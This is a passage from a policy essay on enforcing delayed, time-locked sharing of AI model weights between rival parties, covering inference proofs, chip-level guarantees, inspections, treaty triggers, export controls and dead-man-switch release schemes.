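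To make a proof, the sharer records the intermediate numbers in the model's calculation and turns the rules connecting them into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points. For example, *x*² and 5*x* − 6 are equal only when *x* is 2 or 3. If the verifier picks *x* at random from an enormous range, a false equation will almost certainly fail. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates an error probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³, or roughly one in 10³¹, for a system built on this principle.

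Until recently, such proofs were far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Two much faster systems, Solberg's Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, appeared in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve as a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

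The table gives Solberg's comparison of these two with zkLLM, a system from 2024.

| System | Model | Parameters | Text covered | Proving time, one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32.5 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | No |
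| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Yes |

Solberg puts the cost of the two Sable proofs at 6.4 and 28 cents. If the GPU costs $3 an hour, FlashProve's batch would cost about 19 cents, or less than a cent per request. FlashProve also takes 39 minutes to prepare the commitment, which covers about 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor.

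FlashProve's model is by far the largest of these, and proofs this fast are recent. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) ran proofs that check a sample of the layers in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, though only once. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework for DeepSeek-V3, which is larger than Maverick.

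Computing a commitment can also be slow. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about training, reports commitment times of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters for models of up to 13 billion. At that rate, a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 15 hours, which is still acceptable for a monthly deposit.

FlashProve's proofs take about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Proving every reply would be expensive, but checking a deposit takes only a few proofs. If a sharer deposits a weak model but uses a better one for at least half its replies, ten random checks have a 99.9 percent chance of catching the substitution. Ten Sable proofs of 4,096 tokens would cost 64 cents.

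More seriously, both systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can depend on the order of additions. A tiny rounding difference can change one token and then every token after it. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position.

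The sharer would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the original 86 percent of the time, and its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is 8.3 percent worse. On two newer Qwen models, scores on two common tests fell by less than two percentage points. If the sharer kept serving the ordinary version, the proofs would cover only the whole-number version, which the sharer could make from a weaker model.

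Song proposes to prove ordinary floating-point replies instead, by allowing for rounding and checking random parts of the calculation. But with the default settings, just under half of the computation could be wrong without causing a rejection. The main reported timing, 450 seconds of GPU time, is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, so others need to check its claims.

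According to Infobae, FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time and only mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. Sable accepts longer texts, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Ten proofs a month would stay far below that number, though a cautious sharer might object to any leak.

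Even a perfect proof of this kind connects the replies only to the commitment, not to the locked file. The sharer could commit to the right model, prove every reply honestly and still lock up random data. To rule this out, the sharer would also have to prove that the ciphertext contains the committed weights and that the locked key decrypts it.

Nobody appears to have built this for model weights, but it may be practical. Solberg's system can prove the steps of BLAKE3, a standard hash function, in under 3 microseconds per 64-byte block. If proving encryption took as long per block, an 816-gigabyte model like Muse Spark Open would take about ten hours on one GPU. This extrapolation is rough and leaves out some of the work. For now, it would be simpler to let an inspector watch the encryption.

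Developers have their own reasons to improve these proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research group FAR.AI, notes that the proofs also help a company detect insiders who tamper with its deployed models.

### Models that do not exist yet

No lock can hold weights the sharer hasn't trained. Any figure for what the earlier deposits are worth when the sharer stops cooperating comes from arithmetic on the running example, not from a published result.

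Let month 0 be the last month in which the sharer keeps to the schedule. That month, the recipient gets the model from month −12, and the sharer deploys a new one. Under a plain promise, the recipient gets nothing after that. If the sharer had locked each model at deployment, twelve models would remain locked, and one would open each month until the recipient got the month 0 model in month 12.

The table assumes that the sharer keeps deploying a better model every month and that the recipient makes no progress of its own.

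| Months after the stop | Newest model under a plain promise | Months behind | Newest model with locked deposits | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month −12 | 12 | Month −12 | 12 |
| 6 | Month −12 | 18 | Month −6 | 12 |
| 12 | Month −12 | 24 | Month 0 | 12 |
| 24 | Month −12 | 36 | Month 0 | 24 |

A recipient with its own laboratories would fall behind only as far as its unaided gap. If that gap were 20 months, the recipient would be that far behind after 8 months under a plain promise and after 20 months with locked deposits. If the gap were under 12 months, the locked deposits would add nothing.

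Deposits also give the recipient earlier warning of a breach. Suppose the sharer decides to withhold the decisive model it deploys on 1 June 2029. Under a plain promise, it could keep delivering older models for a year, and the recipient would learn of the breach only when the June model failed to arrive on 1 June 2030. If deposits are due at deployment, the recipient notices the missing deposit on 1 June 2029. While older models continue to arrive over the next twelve months, it can restart its own research or impose any penalty the agreement sets for a missed deposit. A convincing fake would remove that warning, so the checks matter most for the model the sharer most wants to withhold.

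Locked deposits also reduce what the sharer can gain by reneging, since it can no longer withhold the twelve models the recipient already holds. But the lock doesn't force the sharer to deposit the June model. An agreement could require a deposit as soon as training ends, before the sharer has tested the model thoroughly. It could even require deposits of the copies that developers save during training. If the sharer then stopped making deposits halfway through training, the recipient would have only an unfinished version, but the sharer would have less time to recognise a decisive model and hide it.

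### Chips that wait for the deposit

A device that binds the sharer's next model would have to prevent the sharer from using that model before depositing it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) briefly considers a rule of this kind. The proposed hardware adds a "guarantee processor" to an AI chip, which monitors the chip's work and can restrict it, and a secure enclosure that protects the chip and the processor from tampering. Such a chip could block the deployment of a trained model until it had verified that the sharer had shared the model with particular other parties.

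Aarne and Petrie have immediate sharing in mind, as a way to preserve the balance of power between states. The rule could be adapted to a delayed release by making the chip wait for a deposit:

1. When training ends, the guarantee processor calculates the hash of the weights, encrypts them and locks the key for twelve months.
2. The sharer sends the ciphertext and the locked key to the recipient.
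3. A third party confirms that they have arrived and signs a receipt with the hash of the weights.
4. The sharer's chips run only weights whose hash appears on a signed receipt.

In this version, the sharer couldn't use its own model without making a deposit. It also couldn't deposit a weaker model, because the chip would lock the same weights it was going to run.

Aarne and Petrie object that a sharing rule would be technically difficult without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow provider. One likely reason is that a chip cannot detect whether a file has reached another country. If the chip relied on the sharer's word, the sharer could falsely report a deposit. If the chip required the recipient's signature, the recipient could refuse to sign and stop the sharer from using a model the sharer had honestly deposited.

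A delayed release still needs a third party to sign the receipts, but that party has a smaller job because it never has to hold readable weights or act on the release date. A threshold scheme could divide the signing power among several holders, but enough corrupt holders could then approve a deposit that never happened, and enough hostile ones could block the sharer's next model.

Every small update would also change the hash, so the chip would have to either demand a new deposit each time or allow some changes without one. If it allowed some, a sharer could try to pass off a major improvement as a minor change.

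Aarne and Petrie think it more likely that states would enforce sharing by other means, perhaps with the recipient paying a reasonable market price. They also suggest letting the recipient run the model privately on its own guaranteed chips. The sharer couldn't withdraw the model, but the recipient couldn't extract the weights or remove the safeguards. A worried sharer might accept this more readily than handing over the weights.

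The rule would take years to put in place. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with the hardware built in would displace others in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. If work began at the end of 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034, too late for the June 2029 model. Adding the parts to existing chips would be faster, but the parts might be easier to detach.

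Until nearly all powerful chips have the hardware, a sharer willing to break the rule can move its work to chips without it. The hardware could also be tampered with. As one safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. By the same formula, the chance would be only about 10 percent for 100 compromised devices. A secret training run would need a large number of chips, but running a finished model could take far fewer.

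### Models that nobody declares

A sharer could meet every monthly deadline with a genuine but mediocre model while keeping its best one for internal use. The hashes would match and the proofs of inference would pass, because customers would be using the deposited model. Those proofs show only which model produced a reply, so they can't rule out that the sharer has a better one.

Public models are relatively easy to cover. Aarne and Petrie suggest checking that each one corresponds to a reported training run, which would expose any model that had skipped the process. They add that as training becomes more expensive, companies may be less willing to pay for a model they can never release, so the public models might be the state of the art.

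That assumption is weak for the models that matter most. A state might pay for a secret military model. A company could use a model internally to do research and build better models, then sell only the results.

To find secret models, inspectors would have to account for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart expect covert data centres to be hard to detect. They prefer to track the chips from the factory, because few companies can make them. A data centre would record how it used its chips, and inspectors would verify the records, for example by re-running some of the work in a facility that both sides trusted. They would then check whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a secret training run.

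Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sharer has 100,000 chips, which provide about 73 million chip-hours a month. If inspectors can explain 95 percent of that time, 3.65 million chip-hours a month remain unexplained. To hide a training run that needs 20 million chip-hours, the sharer would have to spread it over at least about five and a half months.

Better training methods would shorten that time, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in algorithms among the main difficulties. They also warn that a sharer could spread a secret training run over many small data centres. It may be even harder to stop a sharer from secretly improving a declared model, because that can take much less computing than training a new one. The sharer could deposit the original in June and use the improved version in July without leaving an obvious gap in its records.

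People may be a better source of information about such models than chips. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and note that they have strong precedent. Many people build and use a frontier model, and an agreement could protect and reward any of them who reported that the sharer had not deposited it.

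## Can a treaty or contract trigger the release?

If an inspector or whistleblower exposes a hidden model, the recipient has grounds for complaint but still doesn't have the weights. An agreement can settle in advance what happens next by including an event trigger. For example, if the sharer misses a deposit, the trigger could unlock every model the recipient already holds in encrypted form. Nobody appears to have written such a clause for model weights, so the evidence on these triggers comes from sanctions, banking and a dispute over commercial rights.

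### The parts of a trigger

To write a trigger, the parties have to agree on five things:

- **The event:** what has to happen, such as the arrival of 1 January 2028 or a missed deposit.
- **The evidence:** what will count as showing that it happened.
- **The certifier:** who decides whether the evidence is good enough.
- **The default:** what happens if the certifier stays silent or cannot agree.
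- **The holder:** who then sends the files or the key.

In the 1981 exchange between the United States and Iran, Algeria was the certifier and the Bank of England held the money. If Algeria had certified nothing and one side had withdrawn, the money would have gone back to Washington. Negotiators can easily neglect this default, but it matters because a sharer that cannot deny the triggering event may still be able to stop the certifier from reaching a decision.

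*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes four tests for the conditions under which states might relax a treaty limiting AI development. A good condition tracks the real risk accurately, is verifiable beyond doubt, preserves the states' sovereignty and has worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second. For a guaranteed release, verifiability should probably come first, because any doubt about whether the condition has been met gives the sharer an excuse to withhold the weights.

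The table compares four triggers for the running example. The ways of abusing them are reasoned out, not drawn from cases.

| Trigger | Example | How the sharer could stall | How the recipient could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Twelve months after first use | Hide or postpone the first use | Hardly at all |
| Capability test | The sharer's newest model beats the January model by an agreed margin | Keep its best model away from the test | Press for a test that is easy to pass |
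| Recipient's compliance | The recipient has stayed under an agreed limit on AI chips | Accuse it of cheating | Cheat in secret |
| Sharer's breach | A missed deposit opens all the earlier ones | Deny the breach | Allege a breach to get the models early |

Finke rates a fixed release date highly on verifiability and precedent. But with a fixed date, the capability gap can still grow, whereas a capability test could in principle keep it constant.

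China's draft export rules of October 2026 show how hard such a test is to write. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of any model that passes one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations in training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. Counting operations understates models that use only part of their network for each token. A laboratory can stop just short of 2 trillion parameters. The rules name no ranking body, and rankings often disagree. A sharer facing a capability trigger could exploit the same weaknesses, and could also choose which of its models to test.

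A trigger based on the recipient's compliance fits the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model, where the laggard gets knowledge in return for stopping its own research. But if someone has to certify compliance before every monthly delivery, the sharer gets twelve chances a year to allege a violation. A safer rule would let a proven violation end the sharer's duty to make new deposits, while existing deposits still open on schedule.

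A trigger based on the sharer's breach turns the outstanding models into collateral. If the sharer skipped its June 2029 deposit, the recipient would immediately get the models from July 2028 to May 2029 instead of waiting for them month by month. A time lock alone can't do this, because neither a puzzle nor a public network will open a file ahead of schedule. The sharer would also have to leave a second copy of each key with a group of holders who could release it early. Those holders would need strong evidence of a breach, since nobody could take the models back if the accusation was false.

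### Ordering the sharer or instructing the custodian

A treaty could oblige the sharer to deliver each model after twelve months. The sharer's own officials would still have to send the file, and if they didn't, the recipient might have to go to court. The International Court of Justice can rule against a state, but it has no police force to seize the weights. A national court could order a company to hand them over, but the company could appeal and would keep its lead during the appeal.

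The parties to the treaty could instead instruct a custodian that already has the weights or the key. The sharer would then consent only once, on the day of deposit. This works only if neither side can withdraw the instructions alone.

The default, meaning what happens if the parties fail to agree, matters just as much. Suppose five states supervise the custodian and each independently has a hypothetical 80 percent chance of supporting a given release. If all five must approve, the release has a 33 percent chance of going ahead. If it goes ahead unless all five vote to stop it, the chance is 99.97 percent.

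### The Iran snapback

The United Nations used this kind of reversal in the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran, the European Union, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution in the Security Council.

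Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted in July 2015, therefore made the return of sanctions the default. The procedure became known as snapback:

1. A participant in the nuclear agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance.
2. The Council considers a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
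3. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions return.

Under this procedure, Russia could not veto the return of sanctions because restoring them did not require a resolution. Any of the Western permanent members could veto the continuation of relief. Iran had no vote on the matter.

France, Germany and Britain started the procedure on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before the power was due to expire. On 19 September, the resolution to continue the relief got four of the nine votes it needed. On 26 September, a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline by six months also got four. The sanctions returned the following night, so the trigger worked as its designers had intended ten years earlier, despite the opposition of two permanent members.

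Iran, Russia and China rejected the result as invalid, arguing that the three European countries had not kept their own commitments under the agreement or properly exhausted its process for settling disputes. The Europeans replied that they had started that process in January 2020. On 18 October 2025, the original expiry date, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had ended. Sanctions need governments to enforce them, so a state that considers them void can keep trading.

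This would be less of a problem for a release of weights, because the recipient can use the model whether or not anyone else recognises the release as valid. The difficulty comes earlier, when the custodian has to decide whether to release them. The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Most of the Council disagreed and the attempt failed. A custodian of weights could face a similar argument over whether a state was entitled to complain. The agreement should therefore specify who may give notice, including after a party has left, and require the custodian to check only that the notice is genuine and that the waiting period has passed.

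### Bonds that disappear in a crisis

Investors in contingent bonds accept a similar arrangement. These bonds turn into shares or become worthless if the bank that sold them gets into serious trouble. Investors agree to this when they buy the bonds, and nobody needs their consent again.

The trigger can be mechanical or discretionary. A mechanical trigger fires when the bank's core capital falls below a fixed percentage of its risk-weighted assets, often 5.125 or 7 percent. A discretionary one fires when the regulator decides that the bank can't survive without help. Many bonds have both, because an accounting ratio may be months out of date in a crisis, while a regulator can act on current information.

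Credit Suisse showed the weakness of both mechanical and discretionary triggers. At the end of 2022, its capital ratio was 14.1 percent, at least twice the level at which its bonds' mechanical triggers would fire. By March 2023, customers were withdrawing money so quickly that the bank was near collapse, but those triggers still had not fired. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, ordered the bank to write off about 16 billion Swiss francs of its bonds as part of an emergency takeover by UBS. Shareholders, who would normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received about 3 billion francs. FINMA relied on a clause in the bonds about extraordinary state support and on an emergency ordinance that the government had just issued.

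Bondholders sued, and in October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in a partial decision that the write-off was unlawful. The court held that the clause did not apply because the bank still met its capital requirements and the state had supported its liquidity, not its capital. It also found that the emergency ordinance was not a sufficient legal basis. FINMA and UBS appealed to Switzerland's highest court.

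A capability test for AI would probably have the same weakness as the capital ratio, since its score could remain reassuring after the real situation had changed. A panel with discretion could respond faster, but the sharer would dispute its judgement. FINMA's order took effect over a weekend and the court rejected it two and a half years later, when a court could still award money to the bondholders. No court can recall weights after the recipient has copied them, so the sharer would sue before the release and ask the judge to block it while the case was heard. The sharer would have less to dispute in that case if the contract set a fixed release date.

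### Who decides that a model is AGI?

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft included a trigger meant to cut off access to AI models rather than grant it. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology. According to OpenAI's public description, the deal excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

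The board would therefore have to certify an event that would benefit OpenAI, using a definition that experts could debate for years. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, linked to OpenAI's ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than a definition of intelligence, but it is a poor measure of whether a machine can do most human work.

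In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. This protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but it would not have protected anyone from a late one, because the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. If the same clause governed a release, a sharer could keep its weights by never claiming to have built AGI. Finke adds that states may weigh the risks differently from the experts they appoint to a council, and may come to resent the council as a limit on their sovereignty.

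Although Microsoft and OpenAI had strong incentives to define AGI precisely, they also made fewer of their contract terms depend on it and used fixed dates instead. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to models and products ran until 2032 and covered models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Under a revision announced in April 2026, Microsoft's licence to the models and products became non-exclusive but still ran to 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

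### When the state forbids the release

Even a perfectly written trigger can conflict with export law. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but the letter gave no details.

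Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has regularly sent such letters to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets officials impose a licence requirement by informing a company directly.

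S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. A single department could therefore have stopped a scheduled release on the afternoon it was due, without another agency's agreement.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Commerce first let Anthropic supply Mythos to selected organisations, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. *Anthropic Export Controls* (The AZB) reports that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke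 its commitments, which also covered future models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing regime with an effective "kill switch".

Lawyers doubted that the order was valid, mainly because using a model remotely may not count as an export, but that objection wouldn't help someone trying to release weights. Lawfare finds it far from clear that remote use is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who sends a prompt and receives a reply never sees the underlying technology, so the company has probably not exported it. But Harvard Law Review considers access to weights probably a release of technology, which the government has much firmer authority to control. The United States had a rule specifically for model weights but rescinded it in May 2025, before it could apply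 to any of these models.

A release to the public may have better legal protection than a release to one state. American export rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated, and Harvard Law Review traces the exemption to the constitutional protection of free access to information. A model that anyone can already download should qualify. The exemption is less certain to cover the first upload of a dangerous model, and it would not cover a private transfer to a rival government.

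Encryption doesn't remove the problem either. Under the same export rules, a company may generally send unclassified technology abroad without a licence if it is encrypted end to end, but this exemption doesn't cover storing it in China, Russia and certain other countries. Anyone who gives out the key, knowing that this will release controlled technology, needs the same permission as they would to hand over the technology itself. A key-holder in the United States could therefore face its own export ban on the due date. The operators of a public time-lock network might argue that they didn't know what their signature would decrypt, though no court appears to have considered this.

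### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to the list of technologies that companies are banned from exporting or need a licence to export. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the controls as a proposal.

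Registration was compulsory from the first day, however. Companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including those already under way at the time of the notice. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, includes licensing model weights abroad among the transactions that need registration. It advises companies to check existing contracts for deliveries still to come. A Chinese sharer with twelve models still to deliver would have had to make this check. Although registration is not a ban, the government learns of each delivery while there is still time to stop it.

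The draft also treats the weights more strictly than the service. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an app or programming interface, but installing it on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. ChinaTalk finds that four Chinese models already exceed 2 trillion parameters, while the largest training runs reach about a fifth of the threshold for operations. According to Akin, the ranking test applies to the model's position at the time of export. A model in the top ten when its developer first used it might have dropped out twelve months later, so a delay could help it pass that test, but a model over the parameter threshold would still be over it.

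Models already published are exempt, and officials have suggested automatic approval for some open-source exports. ChinaTalk observes that this gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final. A sharer on a twelve-month schedule can't do that without abandoning the delay. Longer lags also leave more time for the law to change. If the chance of a new restriction were, hypothetically, 20 percent a year, the risk would be 20 percent over a twelve-month lag and about 5 percent over a three-month lag.

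Ding and Anderson report that Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it. They link these changes to the government's proposal, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep models closed. A state may therefore be able to weaken a release without forbidding it. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argues that Beijing is allowing open releases for now while making clear that it can stop them.

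### Keeping the law from becoming an exit

These powers threaten a company's promise more than a state's. If the law forbids a delivery, a company can usually argue that it can no longer lawfully perform its contract. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties prevents a state from using its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty it has signed. A state that blocked the release would therefore be in breach, but the weights would still be withheld.

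It would help to complete everything that needs permission on the day of deposit. Before the sharer first used the model, the sharer's government could grant an irrevocable licence to transfer the ciphertext and, later, the key. If enough key-holders were also outside the sharer's territory, a later order to those inside it could not block the release.

### Leaving the treaty

A state can also try to end its obligation lawfully. Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Paris Agreement. None specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mainly dealt with a member wanting to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

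A state may be able to withdraw from a treaty even if it has no exit clause. Finke cites three articles of the Vienna Convention. Article 54 allows withdrawal if the treaty provides for it or every party agrees. Article 56 generally rules out withdrawal from a treaty with no exit clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 permits a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were essential to its consent, and the change radically transforms the state's remaining obligations.

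A sharer that built a decisive model would be tempted to invoke Article 62. The treaty could weaken that argument by stating that the parties expect large and sudden advances in AI and intend the schedule to cover them. A breakthrough would be hard to call unforeseen if the treaty had described it. Even so, governments may disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's departure from the NPT, but this has not brought North Korea back into compliance.

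Finke recommends allowing withdrawal from a treaty on AI development in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the treaty gets enough chips to match its members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took around four months, so the members would have time to respond. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

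A four-month notice period would be too short for a release schedule. Suppose the sharer gives notice on 2 January 2028, the day after the first release. Under a treaty that only obliges it to deliver, it must hand over four more models, on the first of February, March, April and May. When it leaves on 2 May, the recipient's best model is from May 2027, and the sharer has deployed twelve newer ones that it no longer has to hand over. Extending the notice period to a year would secure every model the sharer had deployed before giving notice, but not those it deployed during that year.

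The treaty can avoid most of this by letting a state that withdraws stop depositing new models, while requiring custodians to release every earlier deposit on its original date. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, ending a treaty normally preserves rights and obligations already created by carrying it out. But the sharer could argue that a model not yet released creates no such right, so an explicit clause would be safer. New deposits should continue during the notice period so that a sharer can't announce its withdrawal and immediately start hiding models.

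This would also make the treaty easier to sign. Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. In the running example, a state that could stop making deposits at any time, with notice, would risk at most the models it had already deposited and those it deployed before its departure took effect.

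## Can a missed signal trigger the release?

A treaty can keep the release of a state's existing deposits on schedule after the state gives notice and leaves. But a sharer might stop depositing without notice. A dead-man arrangement releases the weights when an expected signal or deposit fails to arrive, so the sharer can't prevent the release by doing nothing. The name comes from the train control that applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

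Nobody appears to have designed a system that releases model weights when an expected signal is missed. Banerjee, Bozhko and colleagues (2026) present their preprint, *Dead Man's Switch Cryptography*, as the first formal study of the general device. Most practical designs come from people who want to pass on cryptocurrency when they die.

### The signal, the wait and the release

A dead-man arrangement has four working parts:

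1. **Signal.** The sharer regularly sends something that only it can produce, such as a signed message or a model deposit.
2. **Grace period.** If the signal is late, the sharer has a fixed time in which to send it.
3. **Holders.** The people or machines that hold the keys check whether the signal has arrived.
4. **Release.** If the grace period ends without a signal, the holders publish the keys or send them to the recipient.

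*Inheritance and Blockchain* (2022) describes a simple version. An owner sets a date on which a blockchain program will hand over the assets, and keeps postponing it. After the owner dies, nobody postpones the date, so the program hands over the assets when it arrives. This takes constant vigilance, and the transfer could also happen while the owner is alive, if a coma or an enemy blocking the owner's access prevents a postponement.

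A missed signal could trigger the release if the sharer collapses or is taken over. The holders would watch for a message showing that the company still exists and that its managers are free to act. This does not prevent reneging, because a sharer that is withholding its models can keep sending the message. After a takeover, whoever takes control could also force the staff to keep signing it. The arrangement adds little once the recipient has time-locked copies, since those open on schedule even if the sharer goes bankrupt.

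Banerjee and colleagues define two modes, one that releases the secret to chosen people and one that provably destroys it. A sharer that feared a takeover might prefer destruction. A guaranteed release must exclude destruction, or the sharer could destroy a year of deposits by stopping its signals.

The more useful arrangement treats the monthly deposit as the signal and penalizes the sharer for missing one, since the sharer is the party it has to bind.

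### Opening every locked model at once

Many loan contracts contain a similar device, an acceleration clause, which lets the lender demand the whole debt if the borrower misses a payment and doesn't make it within a grace period. Without the clause, the lender might have to pursue each instalment as it fell due. With such a clause in a release schedule, the custodians would release every locked model immediately after a missed deposit.

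Month 0 is again the month of the sharer's last deposit, and the first missed deposit is in month 1. The table shows how far the recipient is behind the sharer, assuming the sharer keeps deploying a better model every month and the recipient makes no progress of its own. The table leaves out the grace period.

| Months after the last deposit | Months behind, models open on schedule | Months behind, all models open in month 1 |
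|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 |

The recipient gets the newest deposited model in month 1 instead of month 12. The benefit is greatest at the start and gone by month 12, when the recipient would have received it anyway.

The sharer's lead shrinks by 11 months in month 1, by 10 in month 2, and so on, for a total of 66. If each of those 66 months were worth $5 million, the missed deposit would cost the sharer $330 million, slightly more than the $300 million it stood to gain in the earlier invented case. The custodians already have the keys, so nobody would have to win a lawsuit to impose this penalty. By contrast, a lender that accelerates a loan often gets only a larger claim against a borrower with no money.

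Lenders usually treat acceleration as optional, because demanding full repayment at once can ruin a borrower that might have recovered. They can also withdraw the demand, whereas custodians can't take back released models. Once every model is out, resuming deposits no longer protects any locked models. A milder clause could open the three oldest locked models for each month a deposit is overdue, in addition to the one already due. All of them would then be open by month 3, but a sharer that resumed after one month would keep most of its lead.

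### Why a time lock can't do this alone

Somebody has to hold the key and be able to keep waiting, because a time lock can't be extended once the recipient has a copy. A time lock also can't open early, so the sharer might lock each key for only one month and replace the lock every month while deposits continue. But the recipient could keep the first copy, which would open after a month regardless.

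If proof of a missed deposit were enough to decrypt the weights, no holders would be needed. A strong form of witness encryption would allow this, but Goyal, Kothapalli and colleagues (2020) knew of no efficient way to build it. *Storing and Retrieving Secrets on a Blockchain*, their paper, proposes using a blockchain instead.

Early release therefore requires custodians who hold a second copy of each key, split among them by a threshold scheme. Li and colleagues argue that their timed-release system would also work for other conditions that the holders can check, though a group may find it hard to agree on whether a condition has been met. In the timed version, a program can fine anyone who reveals a share before the set date. A holder who opened a model early after an alleged breach could claim to have believed that the deposit was missing. The agreement should therefore require holders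 to check only whether a signed receipt appeared on a public record by the deadline.

The time lock would still be a useful backup. If the custodians failed or took a bribe to do nothing, the recipient would get every deposited model on its original date.

### Qt's twelve-month deadline

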